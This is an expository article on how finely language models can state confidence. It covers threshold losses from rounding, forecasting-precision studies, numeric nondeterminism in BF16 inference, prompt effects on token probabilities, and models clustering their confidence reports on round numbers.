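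Round numbers make this problem more common. People often set thresholds at 0.90 or 0.95, and models often report 90% or 95%. If a model rounds to the nearest five points, "95%" covers everything from 92.5% to 97.5%, and a threshold of 0.95 falls in the middle of that range, where rounding causes the largest loss. The loss is 0.125 points for each question in the level, compared with 0.0125 for the same step size at a threshold of 0.5. A model that reported ranges instead, such as "90 to 95%" and "95 to 100%", would avoid the loss at this threshold without using more levels.

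Coarse reports also limit an operator's choices. The self-scores that Alves and Vermeersch collected took only eight distinct values, so an operator setting a threshold on them could choose among at most nine policies, from answering everything to answering nothing. Moving the threshold has no effect until it passes one of those values, when every case with that score changes treatment at once. Researchers have measured such a jump in the rejection rate of a real classifier.

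### Scores that cover the whole scale

Researchers often don't know which threshold a user will have, so they score the probabilities themselves. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the real chance is q and the model reports r, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

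The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for reporting r instead of q. If the probabilities are spread evenly within steps of width w, rounding them to the middle of each step adds w²/12 on average, or about 0.0002 for steps of five percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an expected Brier score of about 0.167, so rounding this way worsens the score by about 0.125%.

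The loss of 0.125 points above is consistent with this because the Brier score in effect averages over all possible thresholds. Reporting r instead of q leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold is between them, and on the partial-credit scale that mistake loses half the gap between r and q on average. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is (r − q)²/2, which is half the increase in the expected Brier score. Most of those thresholds are far from the reported number, which keeps the average low. A user with a fixed threshold of 0.95 can lose much more than the average, or nothing.

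The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It corresponds to a similar average, but thresholds near 0 and 1 count for much more. The two scores therefore disagree about rounding at the ends of the scale:

| Real chance | Reported | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.9% | 50% | 0.00008 | 0.0002 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |

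Both reports are off by 0.9 percentage points, so their Brier losses are the same, but the log loss is about forty times larger in the second case. The second error also matters more in practice. Over 10,000 answers, a success rate of 99% means 100 errors, while 99.9% means 10. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 199, the threshold for answering is 0.995. An answer with a 99% chance of being correct then has an expected score of −1, and one with a 99.9% chance has an expected score of +0.8.

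A scale of whole percentages can't express 99.9%. The model has to write either 99%, which makes errors look ten times as common as they are, or 100%, which implies that they never occur. Under the log score, a wrong answer at 100% gets an infinite loss. For rare but serious errors, levels such as 90%, 99% and 99.9%, each with a tenth of the error rate of the one before, are more useful than many equal steps in the middle of the scale.

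### How many answers it takes to check a level

A finer scale helps a cautious operator only if its levels mean what they claim. The operator can check by grading a sample of answers at one level and comparing the success rate with the stated probability. Suppose the model claims p₀ and the real rate is p₁. The usual standard is a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The number of graded answers it needs is approximately

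n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Claimed rate | Real rate | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 4,900 |
| 80% | 85% | 470 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |
| 95% | 97% | 810 |
| 95% | 96% | 3,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected makes the required sample roughly four times as large. The graded answers must all come from the same confidence level, so if one answer in ten gets 95%, the operator has to collect about 8,000 answers to find the 810 needed to tell whether answers at that level are really right 97% of the time. Showing that two levels differ takes more grading. If answers at one level are right 95% of the time and answers at the other 97%, the test needs about 1,500 answers from each.

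If a model spread its answers to the 4,326-question benchmark mentioned above evenly over twenty confidence levels, each level would have about 216 answers. That is enough to distinguish 95% accuracy from 90%, but not from 97%. At the highest confidence levels, it takes about 3,000 answers with no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand are wrong.

These figures limit what an operator can verify by checking each confidence level separately, but they don't measure how useful the levels are. An operator can instead fit a smooth curve to all levels together, as Alves and Vermeersch did when they rescaled their probe's output, so that answers at 90% help to estimate the success rate at 95%. But this assumes that the success rate changes smoothly along the scale.

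### What rounding does to human forecasts

Intelligence agencies have long argued about whether their analysts should state probabilities as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. Critics of numerical forecasts argue that a figure such as 63% implies a precision that nobody has in world politics.

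Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the probability scale into seven, three or two equal bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin, and measured how much the Brier score on each question got worse. They also tried the seven verbal categories that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use, which are narrower at the ends of the scale. "Superforecasters" are the 2% of participants who did best in each year.

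| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven verbal categories | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

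The largest percentages need some care because they are averages over questions, and on many questions the superforecasters' scores were so close to zero that a small change became a large percentage. Their median losses were 10.2% for seven equal bins, 54.7% for three and 141.7% for two, still far more than other forecasters lost. The arithmetic above explains why they lost more. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, an accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. Seven equal bins change the forecast to 7.1%, which adds 0.0038 to the score, or 38%.

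Rounding to the seven verbal categories worsened superforecasters' scores much less than rounding to seven equal bins did. The lowest verbal category covers 1% to 5% and the highest 95% to 99%, so the verbal scale is more precise at the ends. With the equal bins, superforecasters' scores got 86% worse on average for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, but only 1.8% worse in the middle one.

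Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy most for very rare events. The published results show this for superforecasters, but not clearly for forecasters as a whole. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%. This is probably due to overconfidence, because moving a forecast from 99% to 93% helps if such events happen only 93% of the time.

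Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer did statistically significant harm. For superforecasters, the average was 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. An hour of training in probability raised a forecaster's number by about two thirds of a bin, and working in a team raised it by about half a bin. Education and numeracy made no clear difference.

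Steps of nine points may understate the resolution of the best human forecasters, mainly because the sample was small. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread probabilities, showing that rounding to multiples of five points did any harm would take about 25,000 independent questions at the usual significance and power. Even for seven equal bins, it would take about 3,000. The tournament had 380 questions, so failing to detect harm from finer rounding is weak evidence that there was none. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Participants who answered more questions could apparently use more bins, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from experience and how much from having more data.

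Rounding removes detail, which does harm if the detail was informative, but it also pulls extreme forecasts inwards, which helps if the forecaster was overconfident. These effects can cancel out, making a forecaster's useful fine distinctions look worthless. The last digit can also be informative without being reliable. Someone who can't consistently tell a 42% chance from a 43% chance may still be right slightly more often than not about which is higher, and rounding discards that information along with the noise.

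Adding random noise to the forecasts and checking whether the score gets worse does not solve the problem. Noise that averages to zero always makes a forecast's Brier score worse on average, whatever the outcome, so the score would get worse even if the forecaster had chosen the last digits at random. A more direct test takes the forecasts that round to the same level and checks whether those in the upper half of that range come true more often than those in the lower half. Pulling every forecast inwards can't affect that comparison. The test needs thousands of resolved questions, which are scarce in world politics but much cheaper to get for language models. Kalai and colleagues put their 4,326 questions to four models, several times, for less than $3,000.

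## How well defined a model's internal probability is

If an engineer asks the same model the Canberra question again, the logged probability may be 0.82 or 0.84 instead of 0.83 because of how computers round numbers. Rewording the prompt can change the probability by tens of percentage points. This instability matters because a stated confidence can be no more precise than the number it reports.

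### Why identical prompts give different probabilities

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round the result of almost every calculation. Language models often run in a format called BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078.

Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is too small to change the total, so the result is 1. A model with 8 billion parameters carries out billions of additions for every token.

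Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes from one run to the next. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the parallel processors inside a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, because they may finish their work in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The post instead attributes the change to the varying number of other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip busy. Someone who sends the same question twice can't control how busy the server is, so the additions may happen in a different order the second time.

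### How far rounding moves the probability

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect on token probabilities. They tested four open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on three Nvidia chips and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten test questions in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions, and ran each configuration 50 times. At every position in the reply, they recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and calculated the standard deviation and range over the 50 runs. They stopped at the first position where the replies diverged, because after that the runs no longer had the same input.

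About 90% of these probabilities had a range below 0.01%, and only about 1% had a range as large as 5%. The first figure is weak evidence of stability, because most of the ten likeliest tokens have probabilities close to zero and so have little room to vary. Variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant and roughly constant between 0.1 and 0.9. The pattern was the same for every model and chip, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

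Fu and colleagues trace the pattern to the softmax. They found that rounding errors shift the logits by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. If a token's logit shifts by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d. For a shift of 0.125, this gives:

| Probability | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 |
| 83% | 1.8 |
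| 99% | 0.12 |
| 99.9% | 0.012 |

A logit shift of 0.125 is realistic because neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the software stores logits in BF16 and they fall in that range, they can't change by less. In an example published by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, then 46.64% and 46.65% in another run on the same question. The ratio between the two probabilities fell from 1.133 to 1.000. Since 1.133 is e to the power 0.125, a single BF16 step in one logit would account for the change of about three percentage points in each probability. The change put "have" first, and the two replies diverged from there.

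Such a model's internal probability therefore itself has limited resolution. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were the only candidates, the nearest available values to 0.83 would be 0.818 and 0.835. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists computing the final layer in FP32, a 32-bit format, as a remedy. This would make the steps between logits about 65,000 times smaller, though errors from earlier layers would remain.

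Most changes are smaller than three points. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups that varied in chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of the top token's probability averaged about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. It was about 0.03 to 0.09 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision, and almost zero in FP32. These averages include many tokens the model was nearly certain of, so the figures for uncertain tokens should be higher. Yuan and colleagues found less variation with larger batches, while Fu and colleagues found more. Fu and colleagues used one chip at a time and Yuan and colleagues used two or four, but neither team tested its explanation for its result.

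Small rounding differences can also grow, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and one changed token can change the reasoning that follows. Yuan and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems in BF16, always choosing the most likely token. On more than 90% of the problems, its text was not identical across all 12 set-ups. When the reasoning differs, the probability of the final answer can change by far more than the original rounding error.

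Two programs can also compute different probabilities from the same model. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that one program may round an intermediate result to BF16 where another keeps it in FP32. This is a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the text and another trains the model on it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that two such programs computed for the same tokens. The average difference was small, but for the most extreme tokens the log probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one program's probability was almost 2.7 times the other's.

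Engineers can reduce or remove these differences. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made the training and inference programs add numbers in the same order, and their probabilities then agreed to the last bit. A fixed order makes a probability repeatable but not more accurate, because a different fixed order would give a different number. FP32 improves both repeatability and accuracy, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs compared with BF16.

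### Probabilities from commercial services

Users of a commercial service can't choose the number format or the batch size. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Each token's value changed from request to request but fluctuated around its own average, which is much better defined than any single reading. In tests on open models, averaging ten readings from each of two versions and comparing the results was enough to detect a single step of additional training.

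The average can change too. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints, each a model as offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 sudden shifts too large to be ordinary fluctuation. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The cause is unknown. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. A threshold that an operator set on one of these services in June might therefore be wrong by September.

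Most services don't reveal the model's internal probabilities. Only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities on request. For the others, users have to rely on the model's stated confidence or ask the same question many times.

### How the prompt changes the probability

The text before an answer affects the model's internal probability much more than rounding does. Kim and Kang asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for their "best guess" and the probability that it was correct. The questions came from four datasets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and school or university subjects, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade as right or wrong the same, and changed only the text before the answer. For each version, they calculated the token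 score, which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The question and a request for a short guess only, then "Answer:" in the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
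| The original request for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" in the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The answers are identical in every row. The token score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in the original prompt, but hardly better than chance after a bare question. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the prompt must have changed which answers the model was more confident in, not just how high the scores were.

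None of this was visible in the ECE, which averaged 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 in the original prompt, because the scores were too low in the first case and too high in the second. The average token score was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 in the original prompt.

The wording of the answer probably explains much of the difference. After a bare question, the model may open with a full sentence, which lowers the score of a bare "Canberra". Asking for a short guess rules out most of those openings and accounts for most of the rise in the table. Asking for a probability as well left the AUROC almost unchanged, although it raised the average score by about seven points. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, the prompt mattered much less for four of the five models, but Qwen3.5-9B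 still showed large shifts. However, the bare version of that test already asked for only a letter.

Selection also explains part of the rise, because the models always gave the most likely continuation of the original prompt, and such answers naturally score well there. Kim and Kang checked this with the answers the same models gave when asked only for a short guess. Those answers averaged 0.157 after the bare question and 0.545 in the original prompt. This rise is smaller than the earlier one but still large, although about 40% of these answers were the same as the original ones.

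The choice of prompt can change which measure of confidence looks better. The stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than the token score's after the bare question but lower than the token score's in the original prompt. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the result was statistically clear under both prompts. It also changed in 8 by ECE. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as big on average. In base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the effect was weaker and its direction varied.

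Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that turned the token scores from one prompt into calibrated probabilities, then applied it to scores from the other. The average Brier score was about 0.32 in both directions, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. An operator who sets an abstention threshold under one prompt therefore can't assume it will work under another.

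Stated confidence also depends on how it is measured. In another test, Kim and Kang filled in the answer after "Guess:" themselves, so the model supplied only the probability. When a trivia question had several accepted forms of the right answer, the models gave the dataset's main form 11 points more confidence than the first alternative. The main form was usually closer to what the model would have written. A right answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 68% of pairs it received the same or less. Content did affect the probabilities, since answers taken from unrelated questions received only 18% on average. But on questions the models had got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer 4.4 points more than another model's.

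These experiments used short answers in English, without any reasoning beforehand, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Whether there is one number to know

When Kim and Kang scored the same answer twice in the same context but in different batches, the results differed by at most 0.010. Changing the context moved the average score by 0.583, almost sixty times as much. Repeating the measurement many times also tends to cancel out rounding errors, but not the effect of the prompt.

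The probability a language model gives to "Canberra" depends on the text before it, so a question about that probability is incomplete unless it specifies the text. For a particular reply, the probability is definite (0.83 in the engineer's log), and a model reporting on the answer it has just given could in principle report that number. If a token score will decide whether to release an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the score in the prompt that produced the answer. They don't consider any prompt a neutral baseline.

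But a user who asks how sure the model is probably wants something more stable than this. Confidence that Canberra is the capital shouldn't depend on whether the reply begins with "Answer:" or "Guess:". Sampling frequency depends less on the wording of the answer, but it is still specific to one prompt. The confidence representation that Kumaran and colleagues found inside Gemma is another candidate.

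Researchers who compare stated and internal confidence have often left the choice of prompt unclear. Kim and Kang examined fifteen comparisons in twelve published studies. Six took the internal measure from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, five took it from one that did, and four didn't specify. Their checklist asks researchers to report:

- the prompt and settings that produced the answer;
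- whether the token score and the right-or-wrong mark both refer to the model's own answer;
- the full prompt in which they read the token score, and where the answer starts;
- how they combined the probabilities of several tokens;
- the answer format and the rule for marking answers correct;
- a measure of discrimination such as AUROC alongside the ECE, and how they calculated the ECE;
- the statistical uncertainty of the difference between the two measures;
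- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied themselves.

The list should also include the number format and the software if the comparison concerns differences of a percentage point or two, and the date if the model runs on a commercial service. The simplest precaution is to take the stated confidence and the token probability from the same run, so the comparison uses the probability that produced the answer.

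Even then, it makes little sense to expect a BF16 model to report a probability near 50% to a tenth of a point, because the next run could easily differ by more than that. Whole percentages are precise enough there. Near 0% or 100%, the internal probability changes much less. A logit shift of 0.125 changes a 0.1% chance of error to about 0.11% or 0.09%, so 99% and 99.9% confidence remain distinguishable despite rounding.

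## How many different confidence values models state

Models asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 mostly give one of a few round numbers. The "95% confident" in the Canberra example is one of the most common replies. The internal probability behind an uncertain answer can vary by a point or two from run to run, but that would still leave a model dozens of usable percentages.

### Counting the values

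Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models 3,136 questions from three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0, "no confidence at all", to 100, "absolute certainty". The figures below are averages over the three tests.

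| Model | Commonest value | Share of reports | Share of the three commonest | Different values used | Right overall | Right at the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 81% | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 79% | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 78% | 79% |
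| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 68% | 71% |

The models each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and used most of those rarely. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of reports. The most common value is also a poor indicator of whether an answer is right. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, compared with 78% of all its answers.

Dai and Wang also calculated the entropy of the reports, which measures how widely the reports spread over the scale. A model that used four values equally often would have an entropy of 2 bits, and one that used all 101 equally often would have 6.66 bits. The six models ranged from 0.95 bits (Gemini) to 1.88 bits (LLaMA-4-Maverick), which is equivalent to using about two to four values equally often.

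Some of these figures are inconsistent. If Gemini gave one value 68.4% of the time, the next two a combined 23.7% and the rest 7.9%, its entropy was at least 1.16 bits, not 0.95. The reported AUROC of 0.79 is a bigger problem. The accuracies in the table imply that about 65% of Gemini's wrong answers also came with a stated confidence of 100. Even if its other reports had separated right from wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have been above 0.57, or 0.64 on the most favourable of the three tests. Dai and Wang's finer comparisons therefore need caution, but the heavy clustering is still believable because other researchers have found it too. Alves and Vermeersch's small model used eight values, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

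### Newer models

Models released later in 2026 don't all crowd the top of the scale. In *EarthRecord* (2026), twelve models answered questions about changes in land cover from four decades of satellite records, and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. These are six of them, counting only the questions they chose to answer:

| Model | Reports of 0.9 or more | Right | Reports below 0.7 | Right |
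|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 5.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 4.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 99.5% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

The two Claude models were underconfident when they stated confidence below 0.7, since more than three quarters of those answers were right. Gemini 3 Flash, the oldest of the six, behaved like the models in Dai and Wang's study. The newer models' AUROCs were between 0.78 and 0.85, so their wider use of the scale carried information about which answers were right.

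*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that two other recent models stated their confidence very differently. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence in that range, of which 95% were right, and another 20 a confidence in the eighties, of which 65% were right.

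Both studies sort confidence into bands and don't count distinct values, so a model that reported only 0.72 and 0.86 would look well spread in their tables. The results do show that the pile-up near 100 depends on the model and probably on the task.

### Changing the scale

If models favor certain numbers, a different scale might make their confidence ratings more informative. Dai and Wang tried three kinds of change to the scale, and converted each rating to its relative position on its scale so that they could compare the results. Their main measure, the *M-ratio*, is meant to show how much of the information available to a model its confidence ratings use, with a value of 1 meaning all of it.

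They first varied the number of levels, adding a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Scale | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale, even though each step is worth five percentage points, so the scale offers exactly the multiples of five that the models were already using. The scale gives those levels different numbers, so 95 becomes 19, which is not a round number, and 90 becomes 18. On the MMLU questions, GPT-5.2's entropy rose from 1.48 bits to 2.85, or from about three evenly used levels to about seven.

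Next, they raised the bottom of the scale and kept the top at 100. Starting at 20 made little difference, but starting at 60 lowered every model's M-ratio, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. On the scale from 60 to 100, 60 means no confidence at all and 80 is the midpoint, so the models should have spread their reports over the whole range. Instead, their reports became more tightly clustered. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the ordinary scale and only about 3 on the scale starting at 60.

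The last experiment used odd ranges such as 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86. On the 0–73 scale, a model that is 95% confident should write 69. Many reports were still multiples of five. For GPT-5.2, the share was 77% on the 0–73 scale, compared with 94% on the ordinary one. On a scale from 3 to 38 the share was 58%, although only 7 of the 36 available numbers are multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of reports on that scale, depending on the model, were clearly outside the permitted range. GPT-5.2 made the fewest such errors and Qwen3-30B the most.

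### Where the round numbers come from

Dai and Wang think the models favour numbers that were common in their training text. As evidence, they looked at the token probabilities at the point where two open models write their confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92% of the probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94% in Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, these figures fell to 67% and 70%. The probabilities closely followed how often the models wrote multiples of five.

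This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model picks its stated number from those token probabilities, so the two were bound to agree. The probabilities rule out the possibility that the model assigns similar chances to 93, 94 and 95 and happens to land on 95, but they don't explain why 95 is so much more probable. A model with only a rough idea of its confidence would have the same probabilities if it had learned that people express rough ideas in round numbers.

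A general tendency to produce round numbers can't explain the round confidence values, at least in smaller open models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of these models for a random whole number within various ranges and calculated the exact probability of each reply. Before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models picked multiples of ten about as often as they would if every number were equally likely. After it, they picked them at 0% to 12% of that rate. So an assistant that readily states 90 as its confidence will almost never pick 90 as a random number. The round confidence values come from something specific to the request for a confidence rating, possibly just the way people write about confidence.

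### How strong the case for a 0–20 scale is

Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale as an alternative to the usual one. Their recommendation depends heavily on the M-ratio, which they don't calculate in the standard way.

The M-ratio comes from experiments on perception. Suppose a person says whether a faint light flashed on the left or the right of a screen, then rates her confidence. Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells left from right. Her meta-d′, calculated from her confidence ratings, is the sensitivity that someone with perfect insight into their own evidence would need to produce ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as hers do. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.6, the M-ratio is 0.8, which means her ratings did not reflect some of what she saw.

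In Dai and Wang's version, both quantities have the same form:

Φ⁻¹(share of right answers rated above a cut-off) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers rated above it)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The formulas for d′ and meta-d′ differ only in the cut-off, which is the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion" for d′ and a confidence of 0.9 or 0.95 for meta-d′. Both therefore measure how well the confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers, not how well the model does the task, so their ratio is not the share of the model's knowledge that its ratings reflect.

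The standard calculation would not have worked here either, because it needs a choice between two alternatives. MMLU questions have four options, TruthfulQA questions vary in how many they have, and GSM8K problems have none. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) explains that when researchers apply the calculation to open questions, both quantities in the M-ratio come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio ends up near 1 regardless of the model. An earlier version of the paper used the M-ratio, but Cacioli replaced it with a measure of how much the confidence signal reduces uncertainty about correctness. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) still recommends meta-d′ for AI systems "whenever possible", but acknowledges recent evidence that the M-ratio is not fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency towards high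 or low confidence.

The fixed cut-off also affects the scales differently. The values above the 0.9 cut-off, which count as high confidence, are 10 on the 0–10 scale, 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale. This could explain some of the 0–20 scale's advantage.

The calibration results don't settle the matter, because the improvement from using a coarser scale depends on how the answers are grouped. When Dai and Wang grouped answers to the MMLU questions into ten equal ranges of confidence, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. When they used ten groups with equal numbers of answers instead, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick's improvement shrank in the same way, from 0.033 to 0.003. When most reports share two or three values, the ECE depends a lot on which groups those values fall into.

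Dai and Wang ran most of the experiments with a single prompt and at temperature zero, where a model always writes its most probable number. This hides some variation. If "95" is slightly more probable than "90" for one answer and far more probable for another, both answers get 95. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2 still wrote multiples of five 88% of the time. The 0–20 scale also kept its advantage under two other prompts, one asking the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster and one reversing the ends of the scale. Dai and Wang tested temperature on two models and the prompts on GPT-5.2 alone, and both tests used only the MMLU questions.

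Other prompts can change the spread considerably. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten commercial models, which judged whether texts were faithful to their sources and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Adding a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past spread the scores much more evenly over the scale and reduced calibration error by about four percentage points. The number of distinct values a model states therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

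Studies of AI judges, which rate the quality of other texts, don't support a single best scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with human raters on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. Rating an essay is a different task from rating one's own answer, but scores crowd together in both. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores bunched near the top of the scale, with frequent ties between good and bad responses.

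### Choosing a threshold when few values exist

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) examines how using only a few confidence values affects a rule for when a model should abstain. In the study, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, labeled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and gave each label a confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98, with 95 making up more than half of its reports.

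Suppose an operator wants at least 98% of the released labels to be right. At one threshold setting, the system withholds 23.6% of the labels, and 97.9% of the rest are right. At the next setting, it withholds 39.7%, and 98.7% of the rest are right. No setting falls between these two because about 140 labels share the same confidence value. To reach the target, the operator has to withhold all of them, although about 133 are right and only about 7 are wrong.

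The example is a little unlucky, because about 14 of the 666 labels released at the first setting were wrong, and one fewer error would have met the target. The operator could also withhold a random part of the tied group. Withholding about 23 of the 140 would bring the expected accuracy to 98% with only about 26% of all labels withheld. But this would treat equally rated cases differently for no reason, which could be hard to defend if the cases were loan applications or medical images.

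The same gaps also complicate comparisons between methods. Researchers often summarize a method's performance by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, or AUARC. The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withholds more answers, starting with the least confident, and the area is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. A method with few distinct confidence values gives only a few points on the curve, so researchers must decide how to join them. Many use a standard software function that draws straight lines. Merdjanovska and her co-authors argue for steps, which keep accuracy at its last level until the next threshold.

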